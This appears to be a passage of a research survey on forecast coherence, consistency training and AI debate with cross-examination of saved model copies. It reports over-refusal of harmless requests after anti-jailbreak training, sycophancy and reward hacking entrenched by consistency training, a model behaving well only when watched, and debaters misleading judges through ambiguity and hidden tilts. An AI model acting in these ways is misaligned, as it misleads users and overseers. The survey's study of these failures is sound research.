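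Kotawala measures the mismatch as the straight-line distance to the nearest coherent forecast, instead of the largest single change. For sets in which exactly one outcome will happen, the average was 0.118. In a set of four outcomes, that corresponds to a total about 24 points away from 100%. In a rerun on these sets with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 without reasoning, the average was 0.072, or about 14 points. The mismatches were smaller but no less common, with 97.8% of the combinations still incoherent.

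In another test, Kotawala showed each of four models only one of four sectors from the start and asked how likely that sector was to produce the largest stock market launch by an American AI start-up in 2026. Their answers were 39%, 73%, 67% and 71%, a total of 250%. Each model may have judged its own sector plausible without comparing it with the others.

To test whether isolation was responsible, Kotawala took 20 such questions and showed the models all the possible outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must add up to 100%, and the other models' first answers. The average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298. The distance fell on 16 questions and rose on three, but none of the 20 sets of answers became fully coherent. Because the models saw the rule and the other answers at the same time, the experiment can't separate their effects.

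This improvement is much smaller than the one Andrews and Sarkar found, perhaps because each model still controlled only one number. A model given a total of 250% has evidence that the answers are too high, but not of how much the others will lower theirs. If one model writes the whole list, it can make the numbers add up. A developer could also have every model answer every question coherently and then average the results. The average of coherent forecasts is always coherent, but using four models this way takes four times as many answers.

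### Remarks that should not matter

The wording of the prompt can also make forecasts incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the user, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way". Most of the seven notes they tried made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, including the one about coffee and one about a phone battery at 70%. Incoherence rose most when the user said they felt optimistic about the stock, or said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Some notes raised the arbitrage profit about tenfold.

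A suggested number can make a model's answers incoherent without moving any single answer very far. Suppose a model moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. An event at 30% becomes 34%, while its opposite stays at 70%, so the total is 104%. The same happens to every event and its opposite, because the two probabilities should average 50% and the model pulls both towards 70%. A bettor could then guarantee a profit of 0.02 per unit staked, about ten times the model's usual score.

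In that experiment, the same remark accompanied all 14 questions, whereas the landlord and the tenant would each make a remark in their own favour. If both are sure of winning, a model that gives a little weight to each person's confidence will raise both forecasts.

Even relevant information had mixed effects. The model became more coherent when the prompt included a table of how often past returns had fallen into each range. It became much less coherent when the prompt told it to count those returns itself, possibly because it counted differently in separate sessions. Adding the company's name and a news headline also increased incoherence. Forecasters can reasonably use a headline, but the model has to decide in each session how much weight to give it.

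### How much is chance

Some incoherence comes from the randomness with which models choose their words, and asking the same questions repeatedly can show how much. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B every question five times, and 95% of the answers were identical all five times. Averaging the five answers improved coherence only modestly. Randomness therefore explained very little of the incoherence, and the model's stable answers to individual questions were inconsistent with each other.

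Kotawala's evidence supports the same conclusion for mixtures of models. Each forecast in his main experiment was an average of eight samples. Using 16 and then 32 samples with three of the models barely changed the distances, so the models really did disagree. His two other controls are harder to interpret. When he mixed four runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of four different models, between 22% and 60% of the distance remained. When he also removed the deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words, some distance remained on every kind of question, and on some kinds it increased. He concludes that chance is not the source. But if he made each run coherent before mixing, as in the main experiment, identical runs could not have contradicted each other, so the remaining distance must reflect some variation between runs.

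Potash separated the two causes by asking some questions in three wordings. A model is unstable if its gap changes between wordings and averages to zero, but its judgments are inconsistent if the gap persists across wordings. The table gives gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

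| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Variation between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it comes from a smaller set of questions and gives more weight to large errors. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but asking again would help GLM much more. The persistent gap was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. For the other three models, the estimates are too uncertain to tell. The persistent errors also differed from item to item, so a developer couldn't remove them by shifting all of a model's answers in one direction.

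GPT-5.1's forecasts show that the role of chance can depend on the relation between the outcomes. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs, the squared error in the total fell by 76% for an event and its opposite, but by only 21% for sets of three or more outcomes. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine tenths of the squared error due to chance, so these reductions imply that chance caused about 85% of the error for the pairs but only about a quarter for the larger sets. One possible reason is that a model asked about one of several outcomes may overrate it every time, as the four models did with the stock market launch.

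Sampling noise is thus the main source of incoherence in GPT-5.1's simplest pairs, but not in its larger sets, the stock forecasts or Kotawala's mixtures. A tester who asks each question only once can't tell whether noise is the main source.

### Coherent and wrong

A forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent, as Andrews and Sarkar note, but in practice more coherent models tend to be more accurate. In the stock experiment, the rankings of the 15 models by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. The older tests suggest that this link depends on which relation between probabilities is checked. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* reports correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 between violations of a rule about conditional probabilities and forecasting error on two sets of questions. For a simple check on an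 event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so models that did better on this check were, if anything, slightly worse forecasters on the second set. Stronger models may also just be better at both coherence and forecasting, in which case making a model more coherent need not make it more accurate.

Within a single model, incoherence is a useful warning of error. Potash found that larger gaps between the direct answer and the answer worked out from the parts went with larger errors in all seven models, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some of this is unavoidable, because when two routes to the same probability give very different results, at least one must be far from the truth. The gap doesn't show which answer is worse, since when it was large, the worse one was usually the direct answer for Gemini but the worked-out answer for Haiku and DeepSeek. Answers were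 no more coherent with wordings that led a model to reason for longer.

The obvious repair is to replace a set of forecasts with the nearest coherent set. Kotawala gives a reason to expect this to help. Let $r$ be the stated forecasts, $r'$ the nearest coherent ones by straight-line distance, and $p^*$ the true probabilities. If the true probabilities satisfy the declared relations, then

$$\|r' - p^*\|^2 \;\le\; \|r - p^*\|^2 - \|r - r'\|^2$$

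The total squared error therefore falls by at least the square of the distance moved. However, Yuan and colleagues give an example in which the repair makes one forecast less accurate. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second outcome can't be likelier than the first, and the nearest coherent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right before the repair and is five percentage points too high after it.

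The example is consistent with the inequality because the error in the second forecast shrinks from 20 points to 15, and the total squared error falls from 0.040 to 0.025. But the guarantee covers only the total, and the forecast for the first question gets worse. The repair also depends on declaring the right relations. In Kotawala's tests it improved accuracy for three of the four kinds of relation, but not for "A or B", where he suspects that some of the recorded outcomes were inconsistent with the rule.

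Yuan and colleagues tried to find out which forecasts should change. They trained a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise GPT-5.1's probabilities for a group of about seven linked questions after reading its forecasts and the reasoning behind each one. They rewarded the model for accuracy, coherence and staying near the original forecasts, then tested it on 1,587 questions published after its release. The table compares it with other methods, including versions of the same model with one part removed. Negative numbers are improvements on GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

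| Method | Forecasting error | Errors in totals | Errors in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Trained model without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Trained model without the reward for coherence | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained model that saw ten forecasts of one question and no linked questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

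The two methods that achieved perfect coherence did little for accuracy or harmed it. The trained model improved both coherence and accuracy, but apparently for different reasons. Without the reasoning, it lost most of its gain in accuracy but hardly any coherence. Without the reward for coherence, or without the linked questions, it lost most of its gain in coherence but hardly any accuracy. Most of the gain in accuracy thus came from learning to weigh GPT-5.1's evidence, which a model could do one question at a time.

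The method also needs someone to supply the linked questions and the relations between them. Yuan and colleagues had another model write the questions to fit relations chosen in advance. A chatbot that receives only the landlord's question doesn't have the tenant's question to compare with its own answer.

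## Training on groups of answers

During training, a developer can have both the landlord's question and the tenant's, and can score the two answers together. This score is called a group reward, which Pres and colleagues define in general form.

### A score for two answers

Their function $\phi$ takes two prompts and the model's answers to them. It equals 0 if the answers satisfy the declared relation and −1 if they break it, and the same form works for larger groups. They always combine it with an ordinary objective $\mathcal{L}$, such as the sum of per-episode grades, because a model trained on $\phi$ alone could satisfy it by giving everyone the same useless reply. There are three ways to combine the two.

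With a *hard constraint*, the developer considers only policies that never break the relation and picks the one with the best ordinary score. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and a rule that is either kept or broken doesn't indicate which way to adjust them. Developers therefore enforce hard constraints when the model answers, by discarding answers that break the rule. In the deposit dispute, the chatbot would need to see both questions.

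With a *weighted penalty*, each contradiction costs the model $\lambda$ points:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big]$$

If the model says "ordinary wear" to the landlord with probability $p$ and to the tenant with probability $q$, the average penalty is $\lambda\,[p(1-q) + q(1-p)]$. This includes the product $pq$, which a sum of separate grades cannot include. A policy that tosses a fair coin in every episode receives an average penalty of $\lambda/2$, while the two consistent policies receive none. The penalty therefore rules out the coin-tossing policy, which Miura's limits on average scores could not do.

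In a *projection*, the developer finds the distribution over pairs of answers that satisfies the relation and is closest to the model's current one, then trains the model towards it. In practice, developers usually sample many answers to both prompts, keep the pairs that agree and fine-tune on those. For example, the starting model answers "ordinary wear" to 20% of landlords and 80% of tenants. Both people get "ordinary wear" in 16% of pairs and "damage" in another 16%, and the developer discards the other 68%. In the remaining pairs, each person gets "ordinary wear" half the time. After fine-tuning, the model's answer no longer depends on who asks, but the verdicts still conflict half the time by chance, because the model produces them in separate episodes and can't match one to the other.

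Repeating the filtering would not help in this evenly balanced case. If the model already favored one answer, more rounds would strengthen that preference, whether or not the answer was right. Each round multiplies the odds of "ordinary wear" for the landlord by the odds for the tenant. If both start at a 60% chance, they rise to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

### How large the penalty must be

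The table applies the penalty to the four policies for one carpet.

| What the policy does | Either verdict earns 1 | Each user grades | The grader knows it is ordinary wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells both "ordinary wear" | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Tells both "damage" | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Tells each what suits them | 2 − λ | 2.0 − λ | 1 − λ |
| Tells each the opposite | 2 − λ | 1.2 − λ | 1 − λ |

When either verdict gets full marks, any positive $\lambda$ makes the consistent policy score higher than the contradictory one. When users grade, the contradictory policy scores $2.0 - \lambda$ and the consistent one scores 1.6, so $\lambda$ must exceed 0.4, the amount the model loses by giving one of the two people an unwelcome verdict. Cheng and colleagues measured smaller gaps between welcome and unwelcome replies, 8% to 15% of the rating scale. A $\lambda$ slightly above 0.15 would be enough for gaps of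 that size.

When the grader knows the truth, the correct policy scores highest even without a penalty for contradictions, and a large penalty can hinder training. Suppose the model has learned to tell both people "damage". Correcting only one answer earns a point but creates a contradiction, so if $\lambda$ is above 1, the score falls below 0, even though correcting both would raise it to 2. Training might correct both together because the same weights produce both answers, but a developer can't rely on that.

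### Copying the answer to a neutral question

The simplest methods fix one of the two answers in advance, so they don't need to score pairs. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) start with a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and make a "wrapped" version in which the user says they prefer a wrong option. In output-level training, the model answers the clean prompt, and the researchers then fine-tune it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt.

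Activation-level training works on the model's internal activity instead. The researchers record the activity at every layer while the original model reads the clean prompt, then train the model to reproduce that activity when it reads the wrapped prompt. They compare activity only over the text that ends both prompts, because training over all the text made the model unstable. A preliminary experiment suggested that this could work: when they copied the clean activity directly into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, it resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

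They also applied both methods to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer dangerous requests that it would normally refuse.

| Model and measure | Before | Output-level | Activation-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B: resists the wrong suggestion | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: resists the wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: jailbreaks that succeed | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
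| Gemini 2.5 Flash: answers harmless requests that look harmful | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Output-level training nearly eliminated the jailbreaks in this test, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. The researchers expect mixing in ordinary training data to reduce those refusals.

For the deposit dispute, the clean prompt would describe the stain without revealing who is asking. Training the model's answers to both the landlord and the tenant towards its answer to the clean prompt would remove the effect of who asks. But if the verdict on the clean prompt varied, the two people could still get conflicting verdicts by chance. A developer would want the answers to match the neutral one only in the verdict, so that the practical advice could still differ.

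### Rewarding agreement directly

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds agreement between answers to the reward. The models choose between options, and the order and lettering of the options should make no difference. When the model has to judge which of two texts is better, the researchers show it both orders, draw several answers to each, and pair answers across the two orders. An answer gets +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, plus $\lambda$ if the paired answer is the same text or minus $\lambda$ if it is not. The reward also includes small terms for length and format. For questions with four options, the researchers use five orders, and an answer gets a higher reward if it matches the most common choice across all five.

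GRPO compares each answer with the average for its own prompt, so an answer can look good just because it did well in a favourable order. Zheng and colleagues instead compare each answer with the answers to all the orders.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot replies.

| Training | Same choice in both orders | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
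| None beyond the released model | 25.2% | 22.2% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 80.6% | 65.4% |
| GRPO with the agreement reward | 83.1% | 66.5% |
| GRPO with the shared average | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| Both changes | 88.0% | 71.7% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary GRPO, which grades each order separately. This supports the view that better grades can produce consistency, at least where every question has a known answer that is the same in both orders. Scoring the orders together still removed more than a third of the remaining inconsistency.

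### Dividing the credit

A joint score rates several answers together, but training adjusts the probability of each one. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) show in *Sample What You Say* that giving every answer the whole score fails in GRPO when the group consists of answers to one prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, so equal rewards all become zero and provide no training signal. They also tried splitting 256 answers into four groups of 64 and comparing the groups' scores, but training this way did not reduce the error.

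Their solution is to score each answer against the rest of its group. They wanted models to answer in stated proportions, as a fair chatbot should when many tenants ask when to book the lift. Let $t(x)$ be the intended share of answer $x$, and $f_{-i}(x)$ its share among all the answers except answer $i$. Answer $i$, which is $x_i$, receives

$$A_i = 2\,\big[t(x_i) - f_{-i}(x_i)\big]$$

Suppose there are four slots, each meant for a quarter of the tenants, and five sampled answers: three say nine o'clock, one says ten and one says eleven. For each "nine", two of the other four answers also say nine, so its reward is 2 × (0.25 − 0.5) = −0.5. The "ten" and the "eleven" each receive +0.5, because no other answer names that slot. Training therefore makes the model say nine less often, although a grader scoring each answer separately would have given every "nine" full marks. When told to toss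 a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, a small Qwen model gave heads a probability of 67.8% before this kind of training and 4.1% afterwards.

The answers to the landlord and the tenant come from two different prompts, so each answer has to be scored against answers to the other prompt. In *The Art of Interrogation*, Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026) did this with questions about pictures. If the question is whether a boy is to the left or right of a cat, flipping the picture horizontally must reverse the answer, and a program can check this without knowing where the boy is. They drew several answers to each version and compared three ways of turning consistency into rewards: pairing answers arbitrarily, averaging each answer's consistency with all the answers to the other version, and pairing answers so that as few pairs as possible are consistent.

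In the deposit dispute, averaging can push each side's verdict towards the other's starting position. Suppose one of four answers to the landlord says "ordinary wear" and three say "damage", while the tenant's answers are split the other way. The landlord's "ordinary wear" matches three of the tenant's four answers and scores 0.75, while each "damage" scores 0.25. The tenant's scores are reversed, so training pushes the landlord's verdict towards "ordinary wear" and the tenant's towards "damage". Once they meet, any slight lean towards one verdict draws both that way. Pres and colleagues compare this kind of training to a cooperative game with one player for each prompt.

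Uscidda and colleagues preferred the least favourable pairing because it gives little reward for lucky matches. With 16 answers on each side, a model that guesses at random receives an average reward of about 0.14, compared with 0.5 under the other two methods. But in the example above, every answer can be paired with an opposite one, so all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that pair of prompts.

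### Scores that measure degrees

If the score can only be 0 or −1, two forecasts that total 101% get the same score as two that total 130%. Reinforcement learning for hyperproperties, which are requirements on several runs, uses graded scores. *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) turns a formula about several runs into a number showing how far the runs are from breaking it. If the rule is that a quantity must stay below a limit, the score is the limit minus the quantity. Forecasts of 60% and 70% that should total at most 100% would therefore score −30 points. When several rules must hold, the lowest score counts, so a model can't make up for breaking one rule by doing well on another.

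In one of their tests, a firefighter and a medic move around a small grid. They must stay close together, and the medic may not enter a burning square until the firefighter has put out the fire. On a grid of nine squares, the medic took about 144 steps on average to rescue everyone, compared with 787 when the same learning algorithm used hand-written rewards. In another test, two robots had to reach their goals without colliding. They needed fewer steps than with the ordinary rewards on three of four maps, but had more collisions on two. Hsu and colleagues did not test language models. Their second agent can also respond to what the first one does, whereas the chatbot has to answer the tenant without access to its answer to the landlord.

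When the answers are probabilities, the arbitrage profit is already a graded score. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that different training could make forecasts more coherent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes one such method, in which a "trader" looks for Dutch books against the model's stated probabilities and training penalises the model by the trader's profit. The trader was at first an exact calculation and later a small network that learned to find profitable bets.

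Dragonevskiy also argues that ordinary training on text can teach incoherence. Suppose that 80% of the texts written in a landlord's style blame the tenant, but only 20% of those in a tenant's style do. A model that predicts text perfectly will put the probability that the tenant is at fault at 80% or 20%, depending on the style of the question. A bettor who buys a £1 ticket on the tenant being at fault for 20p and sells another for 80p keeps 60p whoever is at fault. Dragonevskiy accepts that style is evidence about what a writer will say next, but argues that the style of a question is no evidence about the carpet, and that the model can learn this only from a declared relation.

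The penalty reduced incoherence between the probabilities of events and their opposites about a hundredfold. But half of the first runs collapsed into uninformative answers, which can still be coherent. A forecaster who gives everything a 50% chance, for example, never contradicts themselves about an event and its opposite. Adding a term that rewarded well-calibrated probabilities prevented the collapse without reducing accuracy on the tasks. In a larger, seven-billion-parameter model, incoherence fell almost to zero, but partly because the model was overconfident and nearly certain about most questions.

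### Agreement on a wrong or empty answer

Both failures illustrate the main objection to these methods, which is that answers can agree and still be bad. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026), which rewards consistent answers to questions about images, uses a separate reward for accuracy to prevent this. The balance between the two rewards matters. In Zheng and colleagues' scheme with the usual $\lambda$ of 1, a wrong answer that its partner repeats scores 0, the same as a right answer that its partner contradicts. With $\lambda$ at 2, the wrong answer scores +1 and the right answer −1. On MT-Bench, increasing $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 raised consistency only from 88.0% to 88.6% and lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 76.5%. The drop in accuracy was small, presumably because the model was usually right.

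Uscidda and colleagues trained a model without correct answers, yet on four kinds of spatial question it came close to the accuracy of a model trained with them. They think the model already had most of the ability and that training for agreement brought it out. This fits the arithmetic of filtering, where agreement strengthens whatever the model already tends to say, whether that is mostly right or mostly wrong.

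Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency methods, including both of Irpan and colleagues', on models they had trained to have particular faults. To make models sycophantic, they fine-tuned them on conversations in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too.

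| Fault | Runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow harmful data | 72% |
| Exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored | 63% |
| Relying on misleading patterns in the data | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

Output-level training raised sycophancy by 10 percentage points on average and activation-level training by 19, although the 10-point rise could easily be due to chance. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary from one answer to the next and strengthens stable ones. Their sycophantic models kept to a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the models that exploited loopholes did so in many different ways.

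This seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues' results. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models: theirs were already sycophantic, so even the answers to clean prompts often contained the fault, whereas Irpan and colleagues' models usually answered clean prompts well. This explanation is not fully convincing for the arithmetic problems, because their example of a clean prompt contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The starting model clearly mattered, though. Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in Llama models that had not been trained to follow instructions, but had almost no effect in those that had.

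None of the seven methods compared answers to two users who wanted opposite things. A model that always agrees with the user stays consistent when one person repeats a question or asks for a different format. It contradicts itself only when someone on the other side asks. A relation between the landlord's answer and the tenant's would therefore penalise this agreement, which the seven methods left alone or strengthened. The result is a strong reason to choose relations carefully, but weaker evidence against group rewards in general.

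Empty answers are harder to rule out. Suppose users would give 0.85 to a sympathetic reply that commits to nothing, for a total of 1.7 if both people receive it. Without a penalty, the contradictory policy scores higher, at 2.0. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.3, the vague reply outscores both that policy and the consistent verdicts, which total 1.6, so the penalty replaces contradiction with evasion. As a safeguard, Pres and colleagues propose an ordinary reward for being helpful and specific, but this works only if it makes a clear verdict score higher than a vague one. The reward should still allow a reply that explains why the case is close when a carpet is truly borderline.

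### Proper differences and undeclared relations

A penalty for disagreement could also erase differences that users want. Where users' chosen principles diverge, Pres and colleagues would let answers differ and would also forbid an answer for one group from following the other group's principles. This penalises a model that gives everybody the same average answer. They admit that nobody yet knows when consistency makes a model more reliable and when it makes the model too rigid.

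Group rewards still require someone to write the relations and collect the related prompts, so critics might also say that they only move the difficulty. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing the right answer, and that language models can judge agreement and propose the prompts. This is plausible for the carpet example. But about 40% of the failures that Cho and colleagues checked by hand were false alarms, and a penalty based on false alarms would train the model to ignore real differences between prompts. Pres and colleagues also warn that if human feedback defines consistency, models may learn to produce explanations that only sound consistent.

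They also raise a more speculative worry. Strong pressure to behave consistently everywhere might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, including whether someone is testing it, and a model with bad aims could use that picture to behave well only when watched. They reply that a model that describes its own behaviour accurately should be easier to oversee, and that deception is harder to sustain across many linked checks. Both claims need testing on trained models.

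No developer can declare every relation in advance, so much depends on whether training on some relations improves others. Pres and colleagues hope it will, just as training on some instructions teaches models to follow new ones, but they offer no experiment. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed:

- *New questions under the same relation.* Irpan and colleagues' improvements appeared on a different set of questions from the ones they trained on.
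- *Related tasks.* Uscidda and colleagues found that training on questions about depth improved answers about size, and the reverse, and that gains carried over between indoor and outdoor scenes. Training with correct answers transferred only slightly better.
- *More complex relations.* Dragonevskiy's training on pairs of linked claims also improved a more complex pattern in every run, which is more than the accompanying theory predicted. Some of the gain on negation remained tied to the wording used in training.
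- *Parts of a trained relation.* Zheng and colleagues' model chose the same text 87% of the time on one benchmark when letters and positions changed together, as in training. When only the letters changed the figure was 63%, and when only the positions changed it was 67%.

The closest evidence on disputes is discouraging. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found a gain on option order, but it hardly carried over to conflicts told from both sides. They did not reward agreement between prompts, so a group reward might do better. A developer could test this by training a model on paraphrases, reordered options and linked probabilities, leaving every pair of opposing users out of the training, and then asking the model about the carpet dispute from each side.

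## Questioning copies that share no memory

Because episodes share no memory, a chatbot can't adjust its answer to the tenant to match or protect the one it gave the landlord. Police question two suspects in separate rooms so that they can't coordinate their answers, and researchers have proposed using the same approach to catch AI models that change their story in the middle of an argument.

### One word, two meanings

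In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The hope is that the honest debater can always show the judge the exact step where the other side's argument fails. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how they tried this at OpenAI with people in place of models. Two debaters who understood a physics puzzle argued before a judge who didn't. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

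Dishonest debaters often avoided being caught by using ambiguous words. Suppose a debater argues that the stain is damage, that tenants must pay for damage, and that this tenant must therefore pay. If "damage" means any mark that wasn't there at the start, the stain is damage, but tenants don't have to pay for all damage. If it means a mark beyond ordinary wear, tenants do have to pay for it, but this stain may not qualify. Because only one step is examined at a time, the debater can choose whichever meaning supports the step being challenged.

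This happened with a puzzle about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside. One debater claimed that when the air escaped, the iceberg would sink lower and its displacement would increase, so the water would spill over. The debater could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice when asked whether the displacement really increased, then say that it meant the ice and the air together when asked whether the water would really spill. The opponent had to explain this switch within the limit of 250 characters per argument, which didn't reliably work.

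### Asking an earlier copy

The researchers' answer was cross-examination, which works as follows for AI debaters:

1. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent can ask that copy a short question, such as "Does 'damage' include ordinary wear?"
3. The copy answers without access to anything that has happened since, so it can't tell which step the opponent plans to attack.
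4. The opponent can repeat the question, perhaps ten times, and show the judge any of the answers.

If the copy always gives the same meaning, the opponent attacks the step that is false under that meaning. If the answers vary, the opponent shows the judge two that conflict. A copy that chose each meaning half the time would give ten matching answers in only about one in 500 attempts. A copy that chose the same meaning 90% of the time would give ten matching answers in about 35% of attempts, but the opponent would know which meaning to expect.

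Barnes told the interviewer Daniel Filan that she had first thought of making debaters write down every claim they might need, but the list would have been impossibly long. With a saved copy, the debater has to commit only to answers on the points someone asks about.

People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues suggested teams of two for human debates. If a debater seems to have changed a meaning, a teammate who has been out of the room reads the debate up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. The questioner's own teammate then reads the whole debate and both answers, and wins by identifying which answer came from the teammate who was outside.

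The researchers hadn't tested this version, and readers who commented on it soon found problems. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should always challenge. A challenge also leaks information to the questioner's side, because the questioner's teammate reads the whole debate while the other teammate reads only part of it. One reader suggested asking the debater and the absent teammate the same yes-or-no question and declaring their team the loser if they disagreed. But a team could agree to say "yes" every time, and an obscure question might divide two honest teammates. Another reader proposed reversing the question at random for one of them, which would stop teams from relying on "yes" but wouldn't solve the problem of obscure questions.

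An AI debater needs to coordinate with its own copies while remaining unpredictable to an opponent that is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock, paper, scissors between two teams of identical players. Teammates lose unless they all make the same move, but they have no secret way to agree on one. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game has no stable best strategy, which could make training erratic. A debater might also try to force a draw through delay or confusion.

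### What researchers have tried since

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) kept cross-examination but described a problem it doesn't solve. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a 617-digit number has prime factors. The dishonest debater picks a number in the middle of the range and claims that no factor lies below it and none lies above it. One of these claims must be false, but finding the false one could require factoring the 617-digit number, and that may be beyond both debaters. The saved copies would repeat the two claims consistently, so questioning them would reveal nothing.

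That example is easy to recognise as a trick, but the researchers found they could build similar arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and these were much harder to tell from honest ones. They concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could check themselves. This removes most of the theoretical benefit of cross-examination.

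*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers tasks that a person could check step by step, given enough time. One debater writes out every step, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. For cross-examination, the paper proposes either running several copies of a model or asking the same model again with the earlier messages removed.

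Many steps depend on human judgement, which varies from person to person. In one example, a model reviews research on caffeine and learning, and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a serious flaw in a study. If the other model disputes this estimate, human raters look at the study, and the first model wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. The model decides each step at random, using such estimates as the probabilities. To keep the draw fair, each model gets a random number from an isolated copy of the other, and combining the two numbers prevents either side from controlling the result.

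Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task, provided that small shifts in individual judgements can't add up to a large shift in the conclusion. But their published formula still requires about 20 million judgements to settle one objection if the conclusion shifts by no more than the largest shift in any one judgement. The theorem shows that such checking is possible in principle, but it doesn't show that this version is practical.

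Small errors that pass every check can also add up. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a debater who tilts each estimate by too little for the judge to penalise. The tilts can reveal information about a matter the judge never asked about, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even when the debate ends with the right verdict. The researchers propose having the cross-examiner also look for a persistent tilt across several consecutive rounds, though this gives the judge more work. Their analysis is mathematical and doesn't show that language models do this.

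Other recent work has moved away from isolated copies. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses "cross-examination" for a procedure in which one debater does a calculation and the other points to an error, without using a saved copy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that developers have trained models on mathematics at large scale by having one model criticise a proof and another criticise the criticism. This training resembles debate, but it doesn't test whether a model stays consistent when it can't see its other answers.

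### Why two isolated witnesses are better than one

Computer scientists studied isolated witnesses long before AI debate. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted "prover" tries to convince a much weaker "verifier" that a claim is true. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) introduced a version with several provers, who may plan together beforehand but can't communicate once the questions start. The paper compares the provers to suspects who have worked hard on a joint alibi. The interrogator trusts the result because the suspects are in separate rooms and can't predict the questions.

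Suppose a letting company claims that it has given every tenant on a huge estate one of three moving days, with no two neighbours moving on the same day. An inspector doubts that this is possible but can't read the whole timetable. If she asks one employee about two neighbours, he can invent two different days. So she also asks a second employee, in another room, about only one of the two neighbours. If the employees are inventing days as they go, their answers will sometimes conflict. If they are both reading from one timetable that gives some pair of neighbours the same day, questions about that pair can expose it.

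Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser proved in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* that isolated provers are exactly as powerful as a single book of answers completed before the questioning starts. In one direction of their proof, the verifier puts each question to a fresh, randomly chosen group of provers and rejects the claim unless they all agree. If a book records the majority's answer to every question, a different answer can be accepted only if everyone in the group departs from the book. There are enough provers that, on any question, at most two thirds of those not yet questioned can do so. With 20 provers in a group, the chance that all of them do is at most $(2/3)^{20}$, or about 0.03%.

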